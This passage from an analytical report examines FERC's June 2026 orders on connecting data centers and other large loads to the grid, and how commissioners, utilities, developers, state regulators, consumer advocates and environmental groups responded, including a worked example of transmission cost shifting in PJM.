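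David Rosner presented the orders largely as consumer protection. He expected the proposed readiness requirements to deter speculative requests from developers who "shop around" a single project with several utilities. He also urged grid operators to screen their demand forecasts with objective tests, such as whether the developer controls the site.

Rosner was also concerned that a utility might build equipment for a data center that never arrives. He relied on cost recovery agreements to address that risk. He added that, depending on their design, the agreements could also help when customers start paying for upgrades before the data center is running at full capacity.

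He overstated what FERC had done, though. He wrote that the orders "require" these agreements, which are only a proposal so far. He also wrote that the agreements keep costs away from residential customers, but as he noted further on, that depends on the states.

Lindsay See focused more on limiting upgrade costs. See (2026) wanted practical solutions designed for each region. She said FERC was continuing its policy of rolling most upgrade costs into the rate that most transmission customers pay, but added the "asterisk" that this works for ratepayers only if transmission providers use new technology to hold those costs down. She therefore stressed the proposed review of alternative transmission technologies, which she thought could avoid tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in upgrades while respecting engineers' judgment.

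Judy Chang supported the same reform and cited two results. The utility Alliant Energy and American Transmission Co. saved customers about $24 million in 12 months by changing how power flows through their existing network. In San Jose, California, the utility PG&E installed devices that steer power between lines and made room for another 100 MW at a congested substation. That would serve two data centers at FERC's suggested 50 MW threshold, but would meet only a small part of the largest campuses' demand.

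Chang was the most cautious of the five. She described the orders as an inquiry, and her main worry was the new transmission services for customers who can limit how much power they draw. She wrote that these services are a "fundamental paradigm shift" from those utilities have offered for three decades, and that they mean running the system "tighter". A grid built to meet every customer's full demand has spare capacity on most days. If some customers buy partial or interruptible service, utilities can build less, but the grid depends more on batteries, backup generators and control systems working when the system is under stress. Chang asked each region to report what effects the services would have there, including problems FERC had not anticipated.

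Rosner saw the same services almost entirely as a gain. He expected them to speed up connections, reduce strain on the grid and lower everyone's bills. Sorg and Paullin describe a 2024 incident in Virginia that gives some support to Chang's caution. Lightning hit a transmission line, and 60 data centers switched to backup power at once. Demand fell suddenly by 1,500 MW, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. Those data centers left the grid unasked, which is different from refusing to cut back, but the incident shows how much can depend on customers' automatic equipment. Rosner did consider such risks, and he pressed the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, to finish the first phase of its work on large computing loads by the end of 2026.

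Chang also warned that the guaranteed payments in cost recovery agreements may protect other customers too little if nobody has worked out what it costs to serve the data center. Her criticism seems to apply to FERC's own starting point, which bases the minimum payment on the megawatts requested rather than the cost of the upgrades.

David LaCerte told grid operators that if they filed their own proposals under section 205, they would write the first draft and FERC would judge it by a fairly lenient standard. If they failed to submit adequate proposals, and FERC found the existing tariff unlawful, it would dictate the solutions. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty", he wrote, while conceding that the federal government generally does not come up with the best solutions.

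He also pushed hardest for speed, calling for a "breakneck pace to win the AI race". Chang wanted thorough records from every region before FERC decided anything. Both can support a 60-day deadline for replies, but they may disagree once FERC has to judge whether a quick, thinly supported proposal is good enough.

### Restraint by choice or by law

Every commissioner spoke respectfully of the states. They disagreed more about why FERC had left the connection of large loads alone.

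LaCerte treated FERC's narrower approach as a choice the commission could reverse. He wrote that it had shown "considerable restraint", that its authority over transmission was very broad, and that he was "prepared to play jurisdictional hardball". Commissioner See put more weight on the legal limit to FERC's authority. She quoted the Federal Power Act's statement that federal regulation extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States", and wrote that FERC meant to support state efforts, not override them. Chang hoped the narrower approach would reassure state officials, and invited them to speak up if FERC's preliminary findings still raised jurisdictional concerns.

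Swett's position is less clear. In March 2026 she had called federal jurisdiction over connecting large loads very clear, according to RTO Insider's *Swett Affirms FERC’s Jurisdiction in Connecting Large Loads* (2026). At the June meeting, she said that rates for interstate transmission service and the process for connecting new generators had "always been squarely within FERC's jurisdiction," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026). She did not include the process for connecting loads, but she did not withdraw her earlier view, and she wrote that the orders did not rule out a future rulemaking.

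### The Energy Department's response

The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the orders on the day FERC issued them. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not mention FERC in his comment. He said that meeting record demand would require more infrastructure and faster additions of power, and he credited the Trump administration with removing barriers. Deputy Secretary James Danly called the orders "an important step toward improving interconnection processes" and said they showed Swett's commitment to addressing Wright's directive. He also praised the provisions on flexible loads, new generation and cost shifting.

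Both men linked the orders to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. This is a voluntary commitment from March 2026 in which several large technology companies promised to bring their own energy and pay for the grid upgrades their operations need. Neither mentioned that FERC had passed over the central legal claim in Wright's October 2025 proposal. The main differences are these:

| | Wright's proposal | June orders |
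|---|---|---|
| Form | One national rule | Six cases, only in regions with a grid operator |
| Federal authority claimed | The connection of the load itself | Studies of transmission service, and the costs that enter transmission rates |
| Threshold | Above 20 MW | 50 MW or more, as a suggestion |
| Upgrade costs | The large load pays 100 percent | Most costs stay in shared rates, with a guaranteed minimum payment |
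| Study time | Perhaps 60 days for loads that accept curtailment | 60 to 90 days for all large loads, as a suggestion |
| Stage reached | Final action by 30 April 2026 | Preliminary findings on 18 June 2026 |

The row on upgrade costs may matter most to other customers, and See's statement explains it best. She left room for charging large loads directly "in appropriate cases" but, unlike Wright, did not make that the general rule.

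FERC also went beyond Wright's proposal in its provisions on alternative technologies and on publishing upgrade costs, which helps explain why observers disagreed about how bold the orders were. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute called them "far more substantively ambitious" than the proposal, in an email quoted by Construction Dive. Nick Guidi of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Sorg and Paullin that they were less ambitious than what Wright had asked for. Both are partly right, since the orders cover a wider range of reforms than Wright requested but have a narrower legal reach.

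Wright's request had also raised questions about FERC's independence. In November 2025 Swett said the law had "explicitly carved" the agency out of the Energy Department's jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Energy Regulator Maintains Independence Is ‘Safeguarded’* (2025). In June 2026 she described the orders as a solution that "honors the Secretary's goals", but the commission declined to adopt Wright's legal theory or his preferred procedure.

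### Six cases or one national rule

Swett gave two reasons for choosing six cases. The first was that regions differ. Some grid operators had made progress since October 2025 and others had not, and each divides responsibilities with its transmission owners differently. Separate cases let the people who know a region best propose solutions first.

Swett's second reason was that the filings that follow a final rule can take years, and she gave two examples. FERC's rule on studying new power plants in groups began with an advance notice in July 2021, and the follow-up filings were still incomplete in June 2026. FERC proposed its rule opening wholesale markets to groups of small energy resources in November 2016. The follow-up process lasted until about May 2026, and some grid operators still had not put their approved rules into practice. Swett added that a rule on large loads would not necessarily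 take as long.

The comparison makes the show cause orders look a little faster than they are, because they also lead to findings, filings, revisions and appeals. Even so, the PJM co-location case, at about two years, is moving much faster than either of Swett's examples. Hartman, however, wrote that regions often need years to work out reforms of this kind, so 60 days might produce "relatively cursory reports, not detailed reform proposals".

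Lawyers mostly thought the six cases would also be easier to defend in court. Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican chairman of FERC, called the approach "likely more legally defensible than a rule" (Tamborrino and Kirkland, *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*, 2026). Jennifer Danis of the Institute for Policy Integrity said that evidence from each region would give opponents fewer grounds to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). But FERC may have postponed some of the litigation. Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, told Bloomberg Law that legal questions were more likely to arise over the grid operators' solutions.

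The best argument for a rule is that it could have covered the whole country, apart from most of Texas, whose main grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. By Swett's figures, the six regions account for nearly two-thirds of the load subject to FERC-regulated rates. Allison Clements, a former commissioner, said that by "punting on the tougher jurisdictional questions" FERC had left customers elsewhere without the same protections. Gretchen Kershaw of the consulting firm Grid Strategies liked the regional approach but wanted FERC to act in the other regions too, because they have the least transparency. Guidi made a similar point about North Carolina, Tennessee, Alabama and Georgia, where he said utilities spread data center costs across all their customers. Swett encouraged utilities in such regions to file their own proposals, but they don't have to.

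Yet a rule would have been weakest in those places. Many utilities there own both the power plants and the lines, and sell power and delivery together at state-approved rates. Balch & Bingham's *FERC's Regional Path for Large-Load Integration* (2026) explains that if FERC decided who pays for upgrades there, opponents could argue that it was indirectly regulating retail service. FERC could still propose a narrower rule that only requires utilities to publish the cost of upgrades for large loads. That would probably meet less resistance, and it would answer part of Kershaw's complaint.

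A national rule would also have given developers a common minimum standard. Mona Dajani, a partner at the law firm Cooley, expected "six regional answers to the same question, decided on six different timelines". A data center contract signed under PJM's current tariff therefore carries different risks from one signed under MISO's or CAISO's.

Chang also pointed out that because the six cases are contested proceedings, restrictions on private communication limit what commissioners can discuss with the people involved, including state regulators. FERC chose this route partly out of respect for the states, but it now has to rely much more on what they put in writing.

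## How technology companies, power producers and utilities responded, June to August 2026

Technology companies, power producers and utilities mostly praised the June orders. They risked little by doing so at that stage because, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out, the orders did not change any tariff. By August, two data center developers were fighting utilities at FERC over individual contracts. Those disputes are better evidence of what each side wants than the June statements.

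### Public statements after the orders

Tech companies and data center developers welcomed the chance to connect faster, according to *Federal regulators order grid operators to speed power*, an Associated Press report that did not name any of them (Daly and Levy, 2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called the orders "a win for ratepayers, grid reliability, and American competitiveness" in a statement that Tamborrino and Kirkland quote. Nvidia's customers can't use its chips without power, so it gains from anything that shortens the wait.

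Nvidia also argued that new large loads would help pay for infrastructure and so lower rates for everyone. That can happen where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the same fixed costs. But if a data center needs upgrades that cost more than it pays, other customers' rates go up.

Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and the Data Center Coalition do not appear to have made public statements on the orders. Judging by their earlier filings, the Coalition and Meta got much of what they wanted. Both had asked FERC not to impose a rigid national rule. Data center companies had also insisted that flexibility remain a choice, and FERC proposed making its services for flexible loads optional.

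The Coalition may object more to the operating rules. In July 2026 Texas regulators approved a requirement that data centers stay connected through brief grid disturbances. According to Utility Dive (2026), the Coalition argued that the regulators had no legal authority to impose binding operating requirements directly on retail customers. FERC has no authority over the main Texas grid, but it suggested similar requirements in the June orders. It would enforce them through a service agreement, usually with the utility, so part of the Coalition's objection may not apply.

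Two groups whose supporters include large power users responded positively. The Utilize Coalition, a nonprofit, did so in *Industry Leaders Commend FERC for Action on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Its backers include companies that provide grid flexibility and would benefit if flexible customers could connect sooner. Jeff Dennis, director of the other group, the Electricity Customer Alliance, told Daly and Levy that tech companies faced unclear rules for connecting to high-voltage lines.

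Utilities had worried that Energy Secretary Chris Wright's plan would take away their authority over connections. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, responded to the June orders with some relief, saying FERC was "building on regional and state processes that are already driving progress". Larry Gasteiger, head of the transmission trade group WIRES, told Bloomberg Law that the show cause route made sense because it avoided the delays of a long rulemaking.

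The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA), which represents customer-owned utilities, does not appear to have commented on the orders. In its November 2025 filing, NRECA (2025) said it was eager to work with FERC on timely connections that kept service reliable and affordable. Its chief executive, Jim Matheson, went further in *Matheson Applauds President Trump’s Focus on Keeping Electricity Reliable and Affordable*, saying developers must pay for all the generation, transmission and distribution their projects need. The June orders fall well short of that, since FERC left most upgrade costs in shared transmission rates and did not assign the cost of power plants to anyone. APPA, the association of community-owned utilities, had asked for restraint on jurisdiction and protection for existing customers, and the orders gave it more of the first than the second.

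Power for Tomorrow, a utility-backed group that favors state-regulated utilities over competitive power markets, called the orders "thoughtful and well-calibrated". It particularly liked the requirement that each region send FERC a separate report on generation within 30 days, and predicted that the report would draw attention to PJM because PJM's last capacity auction had come up 6.6 gigawatts (GW) short. The group has an interest in publicizing the problems of competitive markets.

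Financial analysts also responded favorably. Construction Dive quoted Zujian Li of the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS as saying that utilities would benefit from a clear framework for deciding which infrastructure large loads need, who pays for it, and for how long. This matters to a utility's lenders because a line lasts for decades and a data center customer may leave much sooner. John Miller of the investment bank TD Cowen thought that faster studies and flexible connections would both help developers get power sooner.

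Utilities' transmission investment would also be at risk if the new rules discouraged data center projects. Utilities earn a regulated return on the lines they build, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in August that Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL were increasing transmission investment largely because of data centers. Utilities therefore want enough financial security to screen out speculative projects without driving away real ones.

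### Buying from the plant next door

Neither the main power producers with an interest in co-location (Constellation, Vistra and Talen) nor their trade group, the Electric Power Supply Association, appears to have commented publicly on the six orders. The producers were probably more immediately concerned with the separate order FERC issued the same day on co-location in PJM, where they own many plants.

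A power producer wants to sell directly to a data center beside its plant because the customer uses power around the clock and may sign a long contract. The data center may get power sooner and pay less for transmission. But the local utility collects less for delivery, and its other customers cover more of the grid's fixed costs. If the plant already exists, the region also loses supply it relied on. This is why Exelon's utilities, which own wires but not power plants, had fought Constellation over the rules in PJM.

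FERC's June orders only partly settled the matter because states still decide who may sell electricity to a data center. Pennsylvania and Illinois let customers choose a supplier, so a power producer there can sell to a data center next door. In states where one utility has the exclusive right to serve an area, a data center generally has to buy from that utility, even if a power producer's plant is across the road.

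Talen and Amazon had already dropped the disputed arrangement at the best-known project. They agreed in June 2025 not to supply the data center from behind the meter at Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant, according to a FERC court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *Updated Amazon Nuclear Power Deal Moots Lawsuit, FERC Argues* (2025). Amazon still buys power from the plant.

A decision by Pennsylvania in August 2026 may matter more to the owners of existing plants than FERC's orders. Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster environmental permits to data centers that meet state standards, which include getting their power from new sources in the same part of PJM. The Jefferies analysts wrote that this "should further close the door" on Talen, Vistra and PSEG Power selling output from existing plants in Pennsylvania to data centers under long-term contracts, although Talen's deal with Amazon appeared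 safe. Their conclusion may be too strong, because a developer can still refuse the state's terms and accept a slower permit, but few are likely to do so because most want speed above all.

Companies that build new plants are in a better position. Pennsylvania rewards data centers for bringing new supply, and FERC's June orders propose faster studies for plants that serve a large load nearby.

### Paying for a project that never arrives

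Utilities and developers also disagree about how much money a developer should commit upfront, in case it cancels a data center after the utility has ordered transformers or started work on a new line. Utilities want a guarantee that covers their spending, while developers want to commit as little as possible until they have permits, financing and a tenant.

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the Exelon utility that serves Chicago and northern Illinois, had transmission security agreements with data center developers before the June orders. Under these agreements, a developer commits to a schedule for increasing its power use and provides credit support. If the project uses less power than planned and brings in too little transmission revenue, the developer pays the shortfall. A developer that withdraws pays a termination fee. Utility Dive reported that FERC approved five of these agreements in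 one day, including one with PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture planning a 1.8 GW, $20 billion data center in Joliet, Illinois.

ComEd estimated that its agreements with eight companies would keep more than $2 billion in transmission costs off other customers' bills over ten years, according to Bloomberg Law's *ComEd Inks Deals to Keep Data Centers From Boosting Energy Bills* (2026). Those savings depend on the agreements staying in force, and ComEd later canceled half of the first group, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. A canceled agreement doesn't bring in the promised revenue, but canceling early can save the utility from building for a project that might fail.

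PowerHouse Hillwood's agreement was among those ComEd canceled. They disagree about when a security deposit was due. On 14 August the developer asked FERC to reject the cancellation, and it has also sued. It told FERC that Exelon's utilities write different terms for different customers and use their monopoly power "as a bludgeon", Utility Dive reported. FERC has standard rules to prevent this when power plants connect, but none yet for large loads.

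The developer has a good argument for standard terms, but its complaint about monopoly power is in tension with how FERC approved the contract. FERC accepted the contract under the Mobile-Sierra doctrine, which presumes that a contract is just and reasonable if experienced parties negotiated it freely. In a separate statement, a FERC commissioner stressed that the agency had not checked whether the terms were fair. A developer that badly needs a connection and has only one utility to deal with may not have negotiated freely.

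ComEd's agreements also raise the question of which regulator is responsible. According to FERC (2026), ComEd said that another developer, Aligned, would be purely a retail customer under state rules. ComEd filed Aligned's agreement with FERC anyway because the agreement might affect federal transmission rates. FERC used much the same reasoning in its June orders.

### Microsoft's objections in Wisconsin

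Microsoft's dispute began with a plan that two Wisconsin utilities said would protect other customers. American Transmission Co. (ATC) expects to spend more than $500 million on upgrades for Microsoft's data center in Mount Pleasant, according to *Microsoft, ratepayer advocates challenge ATC plan for data center transmission costs* (Kiefer, 2026). ATC is planning more than $2 billion of transmission projects for data centers across the state, Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported.

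ATC and the local utility, We Energies, asked FERC in August to approve a minimum transmission charge. We Energies would pay ATC for the capacity that the data center is expected to need, even if it uses less, and pass the charge on to Microsoft. The arrangement would last 15 years after the upgrades are completed. Wisconsin regulators had approved a similar minimum retail charge that spring, but they could not change ATC's rates, which FERC regulates.

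Microsoft protested on 21 August. It said it was "fully committed" to paying for its infrastructure, as it had promised in the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but that the two utilities had negotiated the agreements without consulting it. We Energies' parent company is ATC's largest shareholder, so Microsoft wanted FERC to examine a contract between them especially closely. Its main objections were these:

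- **Cost protection:** The agreements had no mechanism to keep We Energies' retail customers from paying for the facilities, while large customers might pay twice.
- **Leaving early:** The termination fee could far exceed the remaining value of the equipment.
- **Paying early:** ATC had not justified recovering costs through a "construction work in progress" charge, which lets a utility collect money for a project before it is in service.
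- **Oversight:** The utilities could amend some terms without asking Microsoft, which would have no clear way to question their spending.
- **Delays:** The utilities had no incentive to finish on time and could revise the schedule if they fell behind, The Center Square reported.

Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge to help the parties negotiate, or else reject the agreements. ATC had described the agreements in its filings as "directly responsive" to FERC's June orders, and a spokesperson said they would charge costs to the customers who cause them. By 25 August ATC had not answered the protest. We Energies had already said its data center customers would pay $564 million over two years and fully cover their transmission costs, according to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC’s plans*, though it gave few details.

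The state's utility regulator agreed with Microsoft that the agreements needed more work, though it called them an improvement. Addressing several of Microsoft's complaints would also help other customers, since overspending on a line can raise everyone's rates. Lowering the termination fee, however, could leave other customers with more of the cost if Microsoft withdrew.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in FERC's proposal. The proposed cost recovery agreements would usually bind the utility, not the data center, and the Wisconsin plan works in much the same way. The data center pays under a contract it did not sign and may have had no say in. This is a particular risk where the utility and the transmission owner are affiliated. FERC could reduce the problem by giving the data center a right to join the negotiations and check the costs.

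In September 2026, Microsoft also preserved its right to appeal a decision by Virginia regulators, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*. The regulators had ordered Dominion Energy to assign some transmission costs directly to the customers responsible for them. Microsoft did not commit to appealing. A company that has promised to pay its own costs can still dispute, for example, how a regulator calculates them.

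### What developers must offer for speed

Jane Rueger, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, wrote in an email quoted by Construction Dive that the orders favor projects that can prove they are "real, financeable, operationally flexible" and able to connect without imposing unjustified costs on others. A developer would need money and documents to prove that a project is real and financeable.

Deposits are the easiest requirement for developers to meet. In 2025 ComEd proposed replacing its flat $1 million deposit for projects of 50 MW or more with one that rises with project size, reaching $5.5 million for a 1 GW request, according to Energy Central's *ComEd seeks bigger deposits for AI-era data centers*. Even $5.5 million is a very small fraction of the cost of a large data center, so the deposit would mainly deter developers with no financing. The guarantees for network upgrades are a much larger commitment.

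Flexibility is harder to provide but may save more time. Robert Montejo, a lawyer at Duane Morris who represents data centers, said the ability to cut power use could become one of the best ways to connect sooner. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (Savalia, 2026), an electrical engineer likewise predicts that customers ready to adjust their demand will get power first.

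There is some evidence that data centers can do this. They can pause the training of AI models, send users' queries to another site, or switch to batteries and backup generators. Demonstrations by the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research organization, have cut demand by up to 40 percent, according to Utility Dive. In a British test, software from the company Emerald AI cut an AI computing load by more than a third in under a minute. These trials don't establish that a commercial operator would give up the same share of its computing during a long heat wave. The institute and its partners planned a larger test at a 96 MW data center in Virginia in late 2026.

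Agreeing on who controls disconnection is harder. When a customer gets a faster connection and more capacity, Silicon Valley Power, which serves 58 data centers in California, wants full control of the breaker that can disconnect that customer. Its chief operating officer, Chris Karwick, called this "non-negotiable". Anuja Ratnayake, who leads the institute's data center work, said data center operators find the idea very hard to accept because a sudden cut could damage expensive hardware.

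A sudden cut in demand can also harm the grid. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in northern Virginia dropped off the grid after a power line fault, the largest such event in PJM's history. A breaker may work as a last resort for one site, but grid operators would need gradual reductions from the largest sites.

Utilities also doubt that money alone will make data centers flexible. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric said ordinary bill credits are too small to persuade AI companies to interrupt profitable work. An earlier connection is worth much more to them. James Kacergis of TeraWulf, which is building a 750 MW data center, said that customers who want a lot of grid power can no longer expect it every hour of the year, and that a competitor will take the capacity if they don't accept this. That helps explain why companies that opposed compulsory cuts may still agree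 to cuts in a contract.

Developers can also bring their own generation, which suits large companies better than small ones. A plant is expensive and takes time to build, and the developer then depends on a second project finishing on schedule.

### Why regional rules complicate contracts

Mona Dajani, the Cooley lawyer who predicted six regional answers on six timelines, was concerned about deals that companies were already negotiating. A developer may have to promise a tenant a price and a start date before knowing what the region will charge for transmission or how much financial security the region will require.

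If a 300 MW data center with a 200 MW gas plant on site is allowed to reserve just 100 MW from the grid, a guarantee based on reserved megawatts would cover 100 MW, but if its region offers only standard service, the guarantee might have to cover all 300 MW. By June, FERC had settled many of the terms for the smaller reservation in PJM, but a developer elsewhere did not know whether or when its region would offer one. A lender would have to allow for both outcomes, and might charge more or wait.

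Lawyers at Bracewell questioned in the National Law Review (2026) whether the regions would carry out the reforms consistently enough to help developers who need connections soon. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026) notes that state-level retail tariffs for large loads can also affect the cost and process of connecting, so two data centers in the same region may face different terms. In August FERC extended the grid operators' deadlines to mid-November, which gave them time to write better proposals but left developers uncertain for another three months.

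The lawyers' warning is sound for deals signed in 2026, though developers would also have faced uncertainty while FERC wrote a national rule. Terms already varied from one utility to the next, and PowerHouse Hillwood complained that they varied even within Exelon. Once FERC has approved them, six standard agreements would be easier for developers to price than these varying terms.

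## How state officials, consumer groups and independent analysts responded, June to August 2026

State regulators cautiously welcomed the June orders. Consumer advocates in several PJM states were much less happy, and within a month they asked FERC to change the PJM order. Both groups want data centers to pay for the transmission they make necessary. FERC is relying on state regulators to do what remains to ensure this, but the advocates doubt that the regulators can.

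### State regulators and governors

NARUC (2026), the association of state utility regulators, responded on 18 June, before it had read the orders. Its president, Ann Rendahl of Washington State's utility commission, thanked the commissioners for recognizing the states' role and for stressing transparency in transmission rates. She promised more substantive comments later.

NARUC had feared something worse five weeks earlier, in May, when its executive director, Tony Clark, a former FERC commissioner, warned a House subcommittee of "a potential unprecedented assertion of federal jurisdiction" over the connection of some large loads, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026). States also had their own rules to defend, and by March 2026 the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a nonprofit that researches utility practices, had counted 77 large load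 tariffs in force or pending across 36 states. FERC wrote in the PJM order that its finding on cost recovery agreements was in no way meant to preempt such measures.

State regulators had asked for the proposed disclosure of upgrade costs. At a meeting with FERC in February, the chair of Iowa's utility board complained that grid operators don't have to say which costs a particular large load has caused, and that without that information "we can't assign the cost to the causer". Regulators from Virginia, New Hampshire and Arizona made similar points. FERC invited the states to say whether the data it proposed to publish would be detailed enough.

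FERC's assurances on retail authority seem to have calmed state regulators, though NARUC's first statement is weak evidence of this. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the six cases would stay limited to wholesale matters. By then, a bill from Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, posed a more direct threat to state authority. It would give FERC sole authority over retail rates for data centers above 50 MW. In September the House passed a much milder bill that would only have directed states to "consider" full-cost rules for loads above 100 MW, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

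No governor appears to have commented directly on the June orders. In January, however, the governors of all 13 PJM states met White House officials and issued joint principles. They wanted PJM to buy new generating capacity in an emergency auction and charge the cost to new data centers' electricity suppliers, unless the data centers had brought their own capacity or agreed to curtailment. FERC's cost proposals cover only transmission, so they do not address that demand.

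The PJM states also wanted more influence over what PJM files. FERC had asked PJM to write the first draft of its own reforms, and PJM develops proposals through a process in which its member companies have a large say. In July, before a FERC conference on PJM's governance, OPSI (2026), the organization of the region's state commissions, asked for a way to put issues raised by the governors through that process even if members object. It also asked to set priorities jointly with PJM's board. OPSI argued that these changes would get better proposals to FERC sooner.

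States were also concerned about who loses power first in a shortage. OPSI (2026) told PJM's board on 30 June that it had supported an earlier plan under which PJM would tell local utilities to cut a set amount of load before an emergency began, with the states playing a part. The Joint Consumer Advocates had also asked FERC to give households priority over the new large loads that cause a shortage. FERC's proposed services for flexible loads are voluntary, so they don't determine who loses power first when too few customers volunteer.

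### A worked example of cost shifting

Under PJM's tariff, a customer who formally requests new transmission service must pay for 100 percent of the upgrades the request makes necessary. But when a utility adds a data center to the network service it already has, the transmission owner usually spreads the cost over its whole zone.

The result appears in a hypothetical case from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*. The office is a state agency that represents residential customers, and advocates from Ohio, Delaware and Illinois joined its filing. (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, dates the advocates' objections to 17 July and counts five states.)

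In the example, a data center adds 200 MW of peak demand and needs $232 million of new transmission. The transmission owner has to collect $36 million in the first year to cover items such as depreciation, taxes and its own return. Under PJM's rules, other customers pay $15 million of that, even though the data center uses all the capacity it requested.

The remaining $21 million works out at about $105,000 for each megawatt of the data center's demand. With that rate, it is possible to estimate what other customers would pay in the first year if the project fell short:

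| Who pays for the upgrade | Data center uses 200 MW | Data center uses 50 MW | Data center never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's current rules | $15 million | About $31 million | $36 million |
| Guaranteed payment based on the 200 MW requested | $15 million | About $15 million | About $15 million |
| Data center's supplier pays the full cost | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The middle row shows FERC's suggested starting point for cost recovery agreements. It is an improvement because it protects other customers if a project shrinks or disappears, but it does nothing about the first $15 million. Daly and Levy reported in June that data centers would pay the full cost of upgrades, as in the bottom row, but that describes Energy Secretary Chris Wright's plan better than FERC's.

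The advocates' result depends heavily on their choice of an expensive upgrade. At the same rate, a 200 MW data center would cover the full cost of a roughly $130 million upgrade, and a cheaper one would slightly lower other customers' bills. However, the example leaves out regional projects, whose costs PJM spreads much more widely. In a separate complaint, the Maryland office has challenged the rules for allocating those costs.

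Early closure is harder to deal with because a transmission line outlasts most contracts. If the owner recovers the $232 million in equal parts over 40 years and the data center closes after five, $203 million is still unpaid. If the data center's supplier had guaranteed payments for 15 years, as in the Wisconsin plan that Microsoft is fighting, the payments would continue for another ten years, but about $145 million would remain. Other customers would have to cover it unless a new user took over the capacity or the contract included a large enough termination fee. FERC's proposal for PJM doesn't specify how long the guarantee should last. It mainly targets data centers that never reach their planned size, so it may not cover a busy data center that closes in its sixth year.

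### Would disclosure and guaranteed payments be enough?

FERC expects states to use the published cost data to protect households, but the Maryland filing disputes that they can. A state regulator can decide how a utility in its state collects transmission costs from its own retail customers, but it can't move a cost to a different transmission customer, least of all one in another state. David Lapp, who heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, said, "State regulators cannot change PJM's federally approved rules". He agreed that disclosure would expose cost shifts. But if the data showed that a data center in Virginia had raised transmission charges in Maryland, Maryland's commission could not bill anyone in Virginia for the increase.

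NARUC's April claim that states already have the means to charge large loads is largely true within one utility. Virginia's new rate class, which takes effect in January 2027, makes the largest customers pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and 60 percent of the generation, according to American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. If a data center there reserves 200 MW and uses 50, it still pays for 170 MW of transmission. The extra money protects the utility's other retail customers, but it reaches neighboring utilities only if the utility credits it against the transmission rates they share.

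Kansas regulators have their own minimum transmission payment, but they told FERC that it can't protect Kansans when planners build regional lines for data centers elsewhere that never open. Buckeye Power, the Ohio cooperative, and TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines, made the same argument about local upgrades. TAPS pointed to one contract that avoids the problem, in which AES Ohio agreed to credit Amazon's payments to the transmission rate that everyone pays. FERC now wants such credits to be standard, and the Maryland office asked it to ensure they arrive promptly.

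The advocates also asked FERC to clarify how much the agreements would require data centers to pay, which the PJM order leaves ambiguous. FERC first wrote that the minimum payment should be "commensurate with the costs incurred", including any upgrades, which suggests $36 million in the Maryland example. A few paragraphs later, it based the minimum on the megawatts requested, which gives $21 million. *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders*, by RMI, a nonprofit that promotes clean energy, adopts the first reading. That reading would be better for households, but if the guarantee applied only to projects that fall short, a half-empty data center would pay more than a full one.

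Neither Public Citizen, a consumer group, nor AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, appears to have commented on the June orders. Before June, Public Citizen's *FERC Undermines Trump's Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge* criticized FERC's approval of ComEd's agreements with data center developers. Tyson Slocum, the group's energy director, raised a different concern, arguing that payments based on a current estimate of a utility's costs could prove too small if those costs rise, leaving households to make up the difference. He wanted FERC to hold hearings before approving the agreements. A guarantee in megawatts could reduce this risk if the utility multiplied it by each year's new rate, because the payment would rise with costs.

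Disclosure and guaranteed payments would not stop the usual cost shift, which happens when a data center opens as planned and its upgrades are expensive. To stop it, FERC would have to change how PJM divides transmission costs or approve contracts that charge data centers more than the standard rate.

Consumer advocates can still argue for more in the six cases, but doing so will take considerable work. NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation to the national association of state consumer advocates on 21 July, warned members of an "aggressive timeline". Several grid operators could reply at the same time. RMI puts the comment deadline at 15 December for operators that received the full extension.

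### Environmental groups

Environmental groups mostly approved of the cost protections. Sierra Club (2026) said the orders reflected its requests to FERC. In *Statement on FERC Actions Regarding Large Load Interconnection*, Ray Long, who heads the renewable energy trade group ACORE, welcomed the greater transparency. Advanced Energy United, which represents clean energy companies, called flexible operation and co-location "promising compromises" in *FERC Tells Grid Operators to Make it Easier to Connect Data Centers*. Some of its members could sell the batteries and software that flexible data centers need.

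Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group, was more critical. Its federal affairs director, Dani Hupper, called the protection against transmission costs a step in the right direction but wanted data centers to run on clean energy as well. She argued in the group's *FERC Data Center Order Prioritizes Demand, Leaves Clean Energy Behind* (2026) that clean power is the cheapest way to meet the new demand without raising fuel and grid costs for everyone else.

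FERC probably couldn't have granted that wish. It acknowledged in the PJM order that states have exclusive authority over their generation mix, so a state can still require utilities to buy renewable power. According to Daly and Levy, clean energy advocates had urged FERC not to undermine such requirements.

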